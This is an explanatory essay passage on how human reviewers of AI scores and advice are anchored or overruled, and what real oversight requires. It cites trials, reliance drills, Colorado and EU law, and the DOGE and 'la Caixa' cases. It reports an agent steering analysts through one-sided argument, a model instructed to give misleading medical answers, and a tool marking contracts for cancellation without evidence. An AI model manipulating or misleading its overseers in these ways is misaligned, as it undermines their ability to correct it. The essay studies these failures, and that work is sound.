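The agent's fifth coin flip, on whether to recommend the service, had a weaker effect. It shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069). A difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence, so the result is not significant by the usual 5% standard. The data are compatible with no effect and with one about twice as large. The agent's position also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.11).

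That is only partly reassuring, because the four earlier choices strongly influenced the recommendation. Each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The sample was small.

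The same thing can happen in scoring. Before a reviewer sees a mark on a supplier report, the model has already selected the passages to quote and assigned them to a criterion. The reviewer may occasionally reject a mark but never question the selection of passages, which may determine the outcome in most cases.

In ordinary use, the agent's position isn't assigned by coin flip, but the agent still favors certain options. When the researchers ran it without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two analysts who consult it separately will therefore usually get the same advice. If each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree on a given decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), even on a question where uninfluenced analysts would split evenly. Much of that agreement would come from the agent they both consulted, although it would look like two experts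 confirming each other.

KIberblick lists several limits the researchers acknowledge. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary assistant. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the field of agriculture, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The trial is less relevant to reviewing scores because the analysts worked alongside the agent for an hour, while a reviewer may see only a number and a sentence. A bare number is probably less persuasive than an hour of good arguments, but it also gives the reviewer less to challenge.

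### When deference is reasonable

Following good advice is often sensible. The analysts had little reason to distrust an agent that argued honestly for defensible options, and none of the options was wrong. Deferring on such questions also left them time to look for real mistakes.

A comparison with analysts who worked without AI seems to support this defence. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, the comparison was apparently not randomised, because 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without AI. The percentages would then mean about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without AI and 3 out of 50 with it. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may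 differ from those who accept one in skill or in how much effort they planned to make.

Even if the agent caused the whole improvement, the defence covers only some uses of a human check. A cooperative that wants a competent analysis quickly should probably let its analysts rely on the agent. But a public body that wants to know whether its models are right asks for a human verdict to get evidence from outside the panel, and a reviewer who defers, however reasonably, only repeats the panel's verdict. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent "still make the decisions that matter". Organisations could check that assumption for each kind of decision and choose where they need it to hold.

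### A failing system and 48 listeners

Deference is harder to defend when the machine is getting worse and the reviewer doesn't notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They recruited 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

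The participants learned at the start that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The system was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

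Half the participants saw the system's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first, then saw the system's answer and could revise theirs. Psychologists call a requirement like this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they can accept advice.

Across both groups, participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer there matched the system's. Participants would have made some of these mistakes anyway, but many came from seeing the system's answer. We can tell because, in the group that answered unaided first, the unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout while the final ones became less accurate.

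Answering before seeing the system's answer did not help. In the last block, people who answered first gave correct final answers 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The difference goes against the researchers' prediction, but it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. With 24 people in each group and wide variation among them, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Averaged over all four blocks, the two groups hardly differed.

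Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Either the person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did not meet the first standard, scoring 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the broken system alone but worse than people working without it.

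Only 6 of the 48 participants reported a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. The participants who answered first also became less confident in their own unaided answers, even though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. The trial can't confirm this because everyone saw the same figure.

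The conditions were artificial, since a real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine as well as a recording. Doctors might find a slower decline harder to notice, but a patient's other symptoms might help them detect a decline.

### Smaller effects and opposite ones

In other settings people resist bad advice much better. In a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The researchers measured automation bias as the rate at which wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate, and found it to be 7%. The advice still improved the experts' performance overall. An organisation can't take either this 7% or the 72 points from the analysts' trial as the normal size of the effect, because the pathologists were doing familiar work with a correct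 answer, while the analysts were choosing between defensible options in an unfamiliar field.

People also reject advice that they should have taken. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident. The Transmitter reports that among 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers with computer aid than without it. Six is a small sample, and if the researchers chose those readers for their unaided results, some decline would be expected by chance.

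The label on a score can affect how people review it, even when the score is the same. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos had education experts review recommended grades for student work. All the experts saw the same recommendations, but some believed that an AI had made them and others believed that a person had. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI* that when a recommendation was harsher than the expert's own view, the expert raised the grade more if it carried the AI label. Parker reports that the resulting "equity gap" was 22% larger under that label, but explains the measure inconsistently, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number.

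This is close to the reverse of automation bias, since the experts deferred less to grades they thought came from an AI than to grades they thought came from a colleague. They may not have corrected the AI's grades any better, though. Both groups saw identical recommendations, so at least one must have adjusted them by the wrong amount, but without a true grade we can't tell which. If a funder's reviewers soften harsh scores only when they think a machine produced them, the funder is treating applicants differently for a reason unrelated to their applications.

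### Judging before seeing the score

The most common proposal is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. The heart-sound trial found no such benefit, and the analysts' trial offers little support, since 60% of those who had taken a position abandoned it when the agent disagreed.

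An earlier opinion gave the analysts little protection. By a rough calculation, those who had one would have followed the agent around 76% of the time, compared with 86% over all decisions. If about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them (53 points fewer than the 60% who switched when it contradicted them), then 93% of the first group and 60% of the second ended on the agent's side. The coin flips should have made the two situations about equally common, so the overall rate is roughly the average of the two. The modest difference from 86% may partly reflect the kind of person who states an opinion early.

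Both trials measured the final answer, after people had seen the advice and could revise their first one. The first answer, given before the advice, is more useful to an organisation that wants to estimate its panel's error rate. In the heart-sound trial, the first answers held steady while the system's performance collapsed. Someone comparing those answers with the system's output would have seen disagreements increase from block to block, even though most participants noticed nothing.

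Having reviewers judge before they see the score is therefore useful if the organisation keeps that first judgment and uses it as the human label in its random checks. If the form has only one box and the reviewer overwrites it, the independent judgment is lost. Reviewers can still revise their verdict for the final decision, because the score may reflect a sentence they overlooked. Requiring them to name the new evidence would help separate such corrections from changes prompted by the score alone.

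### Hiding the score

A reviewer who never sees the score can't anchor on it. This follows from the design, so it needs no trial, but whether the score is really hidden does need checking. The annotators who scored documents for Xu and colleagues and the reviewers who judged simulated customers for Li and colleagues worked without seeing the score.

Reviewers can often infer the score from how the cases were selected. If a reviewer knows that all 50 reports they have been given are unanimous marks, removing the word "concern" from each one doesn't hide the score. The public body should mix them with reports that the panel cleared or split on. In a sample of 500 from all the voting patterns, only 50 would be unanimous marks, and a reviewer couldn't tell which. The "la Caixa" reviewers were checking proposals that the models had marked for removal, and if they were given no others, they knew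 the models' verdict before reading.

Highlighting the sentences a model quotes saves reviewers time in a long report, but it can also reveal the model's verdict. A highlighted sentence about a notorious region, for example, draws attention away from the paragraph that places the factory elsewhere. Reviewers who are measuring the panel's accuracy should get the document without highlights. Inspectors should not see the verdicts either, because they might search a factory longer if they knew that three models had marked it.

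Hiding only the source is a weaker measure. Parker suggests concealing where a recommendation came from until the supervisor has judged the case. If reviewers can see a grade of 4 but not who gave it, any difference in how they treat AI and human graders should disappear, but the 4 still anchors their judgment.

The main drawback of hiding the score entirely is that reviewers lose any help from the model, and in the first block of the heart-sound trial the system was more accurate than the people. An organisation can limit this loss by hiding the score only in its random checks. For flagged cases, a good model's advice may be worth the risk of anchoring.

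### Showing the best case for both sides

In the analysts' trial, the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", according to the researchers, as quoted by KIberblick. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner thinks users can already get much of this by writing standing instructions that tell the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

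The trial did not test any of these remedies. For judgment calls, they fit the evidence that many analysts never asked about alternatives. But when a question has a right answer, a language model can still write a persuasive case for a false verdict, and presenting it beside an equally long case for the true one makes the evidence look more balanced than it is. A reader who then picks at random is no longer anchored but is wrong half the time.

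For supplier reports, a narrower version may be safer. One model could list the passages that support a concern and another the passages that count against it, with page numbers but no arguments. The reviewer would then have to weigh the evidence. These trials have not shown that this works better than giving the reviewer the document alone, and both models could still overlook the same euphemism.

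### Planting test cases

An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting mistakes in AI advice and checking whether they catch them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, and compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. The planted mistake must therefore be one that an unaided reviewer would normally avoid, but not so obvious that anyone would spot it.

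It is easy to make a language model give a convincing wrong answer. In one example, researchers told GPT-4o Mini, a small model, to mislead the user about a medical exam question. It named the wrong heart condition and gave a short, plausible explanation, although it usually answered correctly without that instruction.

Before a drill, the investigator decides how to impair the advice and assesses the risk. Afterwards, the investigator checks that no planted error has caused harm and responds mildly at first, for example with a warning, to anyone who missed the error. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Their paper proposes drills but offers no evidence that they make people more careful.

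Planting errors is harder without ground truth, because each planted error needs a known answer. The public body could take old reports on suppliers that inspectors have since investigated and attach the wrong verdict to each. It would have to mix these with current cases, and staff would need to remove them before anyone acted on the result. However, old investigations are not a random sample. If they include few of the misleading reports that all three models misjudge, reviewers could catch every planted error and still accept the panel's most common mistakes.

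### Fifty anchored checks

In the dependent version of the supplier example, reviewers who aren't influenced by the panel confirm about 20 of 50 randomly checked unanimous marks. Suppose instead that the reviewers have the inspectors' findings but see the three marks first, and that they accept every correct mark and 80% of the wrong ones. They then accept 24 of the 30 wrong marks, so they confirm 44 of the 50.

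The checks should have exposed the panel's errors. Instead, they would lead the public body to conclude that 88% of unanimous marks are right, with its usual margin of error running from about 76% to 95%, when the true figure is 40%.

The damage grows steadily with the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers accept. The last column below gives the estimated number of concerning reports in the whole collection, assuming that reviewers are equally ready to accept the panel's majority verdict on every kind of case, including wrong clearances:

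| Wrong verdicts accepted | Marks confirmed, of 50 | Chance that a confirmed mark is right | Estimated concerning reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 20 | 100% | 500 |
| 10% | 23 | 87% | 550 |
| 40% | 32 | 62% | 690 |
| 80% | 44 | 45% | 890 |

The majority of the three-model panel marks 982 reports, and the true number is 500. If reviewers accept 80% of the panel's mistakes, checking a sample by hand removes only a fifth of the error in the estimate. When a reviewer confirms the mark on a single supplier, the chance of a real problem rises from 40% to 45%. Confirmation by a second reviewer who sees the same marks and is equally willing to accept them raises it only to 51%.

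Planted cases could in principle repair the estimate. If $c$ is the share of marks that reviewers confirm, $a$ the share of wrong marks they accept and $p$ the share that are really of concern, then:

$$c = p + a(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{c-a}{1-a}$$

With $c = 0.88$ and $a = 0.80$, this gives the correct 40%. But the public body has to estimate $a$. If it plants 50 wrong marks and reviewers accept 40, the true acceptance rate could be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the formula gives a 65% share of real concerns, and at 88% or above it gives none. The public body could instead give the same 50 inspection files to new reviewers, mixed with others and without the panel's verdicts. This would cost less than planting cases and would bring the range for the share of real concerns back to between 28% and 54%.

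## When an organisation can say that a person decided

New reviewers who never see the panel's verdicts can measure its errors, but someone else signs the letter that cancels a supplier's contract, usually after seeing the score. If the supplier complains, the public body will probably reply that a person made the decision. Whether that is true depends on what the person could have done if the score had been wrong.

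### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's board has formal authority over its managers' projects. But if the directors know only what the managers tell them, the managers have the real authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose a project. The superior finds out which project is best for her with probability $E$, at a cost of $g(E)$, and then picks it, for a gain of $B$. If she finds out nothing, she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes. He has a proposal with probability $e$, and because his aims differ from hers, it is worth only $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. Her expected gain is:

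$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

She should keep investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it gains her, which is where:

$$g'(E) = (1-\alpha e)B$$

A superior investigates less as her subordinate's proposals get better. Aghion and Tirole say that an uninformed superior "rubber-stamps" the proposal, and in their model she is right to, because choosing for herself would risk a much worse outcome.

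The same reasoning applies to someone reviewing unanimous marks in the supplier example. The panel always gives a verdict, so $e = 1$. If a right verdict is worth $B$ and a wrong one nothing, $\alpha$ is the chance that the mark is right. A reviewer who believes the 96% figure expects to gain only $0.04B$ from investigating. In the dependent version, where 40% of the marks are right, the gain is $0.60B$, or fifteen times as much. The superior in the model knows $\alpha$, but a reviewer without ground truth has to guess it and will probably guess too high after seeing three models agree.

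Unlike the subordinate, a language model has no career to advance, but the people who write its prompt and set its threshold have their own aims. If the reviewer approves everything, those people have the real authority, even if they never look at a case.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that weaken a superior's control, including too many decisions, too little time and a rule that several superiors must agree before they can intervene. They also observe that directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once a document is finished usually have to accept it. Most people who review scores are in the same position, because they get involved only after the score has been produced.

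### What a reviewer needs

To correct a wrong score, a reviewer has to notice the mistake and then act on it. They need competence, enough time, and evidence other than the score to notice it. They also need the power to reject the score, and rejecting it must not be too hard on them. All of these conditions are necessary, because even an expert with plenty of time can't correct a score if a manager can ignore their conclusion.

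A competent reviewer knows the subject and where the system tends to fail. Someone reviewing supplier reports, for example, should recognise "document storage" as a possible sign of confiscated passports and know that the models often miss it. The reviewer also needs other evidence that addresses the same question, such as an inspector's interviews with workers rather than a second summary of the same report.

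Time is the easiest condition to check from outside. The panel's majority marks 982 reports in the dependent version. Reviewing them would take one person about eight working weeks at 20 minutes each, or a day at 30 seconds each. If the public body has set aside one day, its reviewers can't be doing much more than approving.

The power to refuse means that a refusal stands unless someone gives a reason to reverse it. A reviewer who may only "raise concerns" doesn't have this power.

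The cost of refusing matters more when nobody knows the right answers. Let $q$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a score is wrong, $d$ the chance that anyone would discover a wrong approval, $L$ what the discovery would cost the reviewer, and $c$ what it costs to refuse. Reviewers who thought only of themselves would refuse when:

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Without ground truth, $d$ is very small. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a mark is wrong, and a wrong approval has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would cause ten hours of trouble. The expected time lost by approving is 0.12 hours, or about seven minutes, so a refusal form that takes half an hour gives the reviewer a reason to approve. Most reviewers also care about being right, so the formula exaggerates the effect, but an organisation can easily remove this particular bias by asking for the same written reasons for approvals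 and refusals.

The reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation raised a related worry that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal would stop them from approaching it neutrally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that reviewers have an incentive to agree with an algorithm because it saves them from justifying their own judgment. They answer that sending a weak proposal to peer review is a much less serious mistake than discarding a good one. That is true for the Foundation, but it affects reviewers' incentives only if they also bear the consequences of those mistakes.

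### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has written several of these conditions into law. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about individuals, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) explains. The Act protects job applicants who live in Colorado, among others.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the provisions that matter for hiring. If a tool ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at the output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it influenced the decision, even without proof that the employer relied on it.

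An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that whoever made the decision independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The evidence can also show that the employer "made a decision that was not consistent with" the tool's output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks whichever candidate the tool ranked first and considers no other information.

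Business groups wanted a narrower presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute. The presumption does cover some managers who had made up their minds before they glanced at the score, but a manager's denial is weak evidence because people often don't notice that a number has influenced them. The employer designs the process and keeps its records, so it is reasonable to ask it for better evidence.

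An employer that fails to rebut the presumption commits no offence, but the law then covers its tool, and it must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. Candidates can also ask for a person to review the decision. The employer then has 45 days to complete the review and may not use AI to assist in it. Employers that rebut the presumption avoid these duties, so they have a strong incentive to produce records that look like careful review.

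None of this has been tested in practice. Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to correct a violation. Crenshaw complains that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding and leaves both terms undefined.

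California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't cover a tool if a person who can interpret its output considers that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

### European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any given case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Support might include time, but the articles don't mention it, and they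 don't protect an overseer who rejects the system's output more often than a manager wants.

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on essential public benefits. The Act's list doesn't mention research grants or checks on suppliers. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

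Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues rely on human review to keep the "la Caixa" screening within Article 22. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an organisation adds a person at the end only as a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

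The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

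In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority and the score had most of the real authority. The court didn't say how often a lender must depart from the scores before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on them, or consider whether the departures are correct.

None of these laws explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. Colorado comes closest by counting decisions that contradict the tool, but such a decision shows only that the employer sometimes departs from the score. An employer could meet every listed condition even if its reviewers accepted 80% of wrong scores, because nobody has to measure that percentage.

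### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The Trump administration had set up DOGE to cut spending. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of more than 2,000 contracts that the tool had marked "MUNCHABLE".

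The tool made two passes over the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. It extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the department needed the service. Both passes used the same excerpt, so the results were not checked against a second source. The correct values were in a public database, but the tool did not have them. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

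The model also gave verdicts without evidence. For one contract, it recorded every detail as "not found" but still marked the contract for cancellation, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. ProPublica analysed the prompts and found that the only clarifications made in response to earlier mistakes were for cases where the model had marked too few contracts.

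Lavingia gave department employees a list with the marked contracts at the top. He says nobody ended a contract without human review, and the department says its contracting experts and senior staff carried out multiple reviews. Some checking evidently took place, since Lavingia says employees corrected the contract values that were wrong. But many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

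Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given employees little time or space to defend a contract. One employee recalled having a few hours, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. It isn't clear whether reviewers of Lavingia's list had better conditions.

Nobody outside the department can calculate how often its staff overruled the tool. The tool's list had about 2,000 contracts, and the department said it had ended nearly 600, but those 600 may include contracts that the tool never marked. ProPublica could match only about two dozen cancellations to the list, and its reports mention no random check of marked or unmarked contracts. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

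### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

Court records show much more clearly who controlled the mass termination of US humanities grants in April 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes the process in its 7 May ruling.

Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, rated the grants it had made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes.

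Fox therefore had two sources, the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers, but he used disagreements between them only against the grants. Grants that staff had cleared went to ChatGPT and could still be put on the termination list. The ruling describes no attempt to clear grants that staff had rated high. At "la Caixa", by contrast, a proposal stays in the competition unless all three models and both reviewers reject it.

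Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the short descriptions but none of the applications. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. They gave the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet with a yes or no and a brief reason for each grant. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he could see that some were weak. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

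Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices from email addresses outside the agency and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. The government argued that McDonald was the final decision-maker, but the court found that DOGE staff had "exercised decisive control" over which grants to end.

This differs from Aghion and Tirole's case, in which the person with formal authority loses control because they know too little. McDonald knew more about the agency's work than the people who overruled him, but he had no power to refuse. Fox and Cavanaugh could refuse, but they had neither the competence nor the evidence to use that power well.

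DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40 from the Biden years. Because it spared so few, ChatGPT's answers can't have made much difference to the number of grants that ended. DOGE may have used the answers mainly to supply reasons, although the court found that it also used them to select grants. The ruling's account of the process doesn't include how often Fox or Cavanaugh rejected ChatGPT's answers, and nobody compared the answers with the applications before the notices went out.

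The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The agency has since begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Research proposals at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation has published much better records. The figures for 2025 come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, and the earlier ones from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues:

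| Call | Proposals | Marked by all three models | Reinstated by reviewers | Share reinstated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 38% |

The reviewers clearly had the power to overrule the models and used it. Under the SCHUFA test, it would be hard to argue that the models' verdict determines the outcome in almost all cases. The rule also makes it easy to overrule the models, because one reviewer's reasonable doubt is enough to reinstate a proposal.

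The three models provide less independent evidence than three unrelated models would, because two are versions of BioLinkBERT and the Foundation trained all three on the same past proposals and peer-review scores. The reviewers knew which proposals they were checking and why. The Foundation also developed charts for the reviewers that compare the models' "quality score" for each section of a proposal with the average for the call.

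None of the 65 proposals that reviewers reinstated in 2022 and 2023 won funding, and only one reached the final interviews. At success rates of 5% to 6.7%, which the programme has reached only recently, 65 average proposals would have won three or four grants. The models therefore seem to be finding proposals with poor prospects. In 2023, when the screening first counted, reinstatement gave 35 proposals a peer review they would have missed, but it didn't change who received money. The reviewers may still have judged well, since their task was to reinstate anything they had a reasonable doubt about.

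The trial also tested the reviewers' decisions to discard, using 13 unmarked proposals that the Foundation had added to their pile. Both reviewers would have discarded one of these that went on to win funding, as well as the marked proposal that won. They made the mistake on the unmarked proposal without the models' prompting. Thirteen proposals are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the comparison was a good idea, and a larger one would have shown how much the models contributed to the reviewers' errors.

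Funding is an uncertain standard. In 2020, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. One of the two wrongly discarded proposals had also received mixed peer reviews.

After the trial, the reviewers discussed whether they could assess proposals without knowing which ones the models had marked. The Foundation objected that they would then have to review every proposal in full, which would defeat the purpose of the screening. That is a fair objection to always hiding the verdict, but the Foundation could hide it for a small random sample with little extra work. It could also send a few discarded proposals to peer review each year to see whether any would have won.

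### Records of a real review

An organisation that wants to show that its reviewers control decisions needs records of how they worked and what happened when they refused. Each record can mislead if reviewers or managers know that someone is watching it:

| Record | Evidence of | How people can game it | Harder to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule rate by reviewer | Willingness to refuse | Overrule a quota, or only trivial cases | Separate the rates by type of case and by what was at stake |
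| Time per case | A chance to examine the case | Leave the file open | Compare the workload with paid hours |
| Documents opened | Use of other evidence | Click through them | Ask which passage settled the case |
| Written reasons | Understanding of the case | Copy the model's reasons | Ask for a fact the model didn't mention |
| First judgment, before the score | Independence | Enter the same answer every time | Compare it with a second reviewer's |
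| Results on planted cases | Ability to catch errors | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers | Have outsiders choose the cases |
| Outcome of each refusal | Power to refuse | Discourage refusals before anyone records them | Ask reviewers in confidence |

Overrule rates are the easiest measure to publish and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose two reviewers in the supplier example each receive the inspectors' findings and 50 unanimous marks, 20 of which are right. The first reads everything and overrules the 30 wrong marks. The second overrules 30 at random and leaves each file open for 20 minutes. Both have an overrule rate of 60% and an average time of 20 minutes, but the second reviewer has confirmed about 12 wrong marks and rejected about 12 right ones.

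The public body can use planted cases to tell the two reviewers apart, provided that some of the planted marks are right. If it plants ten wrong marks and ten right ones, the careful reviewer rejects only the wrong ones, while the careless reviewer rejects about six of each. With wrong marks alone, the careless reviewer would appear to catch 60% of errors, and someone who rejected everything would appear perfect. Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise measurement, because a reviewer who catches nine of them might, in the long run, catch anywhere from 55% to almost all errors.

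Comparing reviewers is useful even without planted cases. If the public body assigns marks to reviewers at random and one reviewer overrules 5% while another overrules 60%, they can't both be judging well. The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is wrong, and similar rates can mean that both trust the model too much.

Written reasons are becoming weaker evidence that a person decided, because a language model can produce plausible ones in seconds. A reviewer who has read the inspection file can name the date of a visit or a detail from a worker's account, but so could a model with access to the same file. The public body may therefore occasionally have to ask the reviewer about the case in person.

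Who keeps the records matters as much as what they contain. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. About 3,700 more followed after the court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the grant recipients' lawyers to seek evidence. An organisation can make such omissions harder by having its software automatically log every score, reviewer's verdict and later change, and by keeping the log where the people who made the decisions can't edit it.
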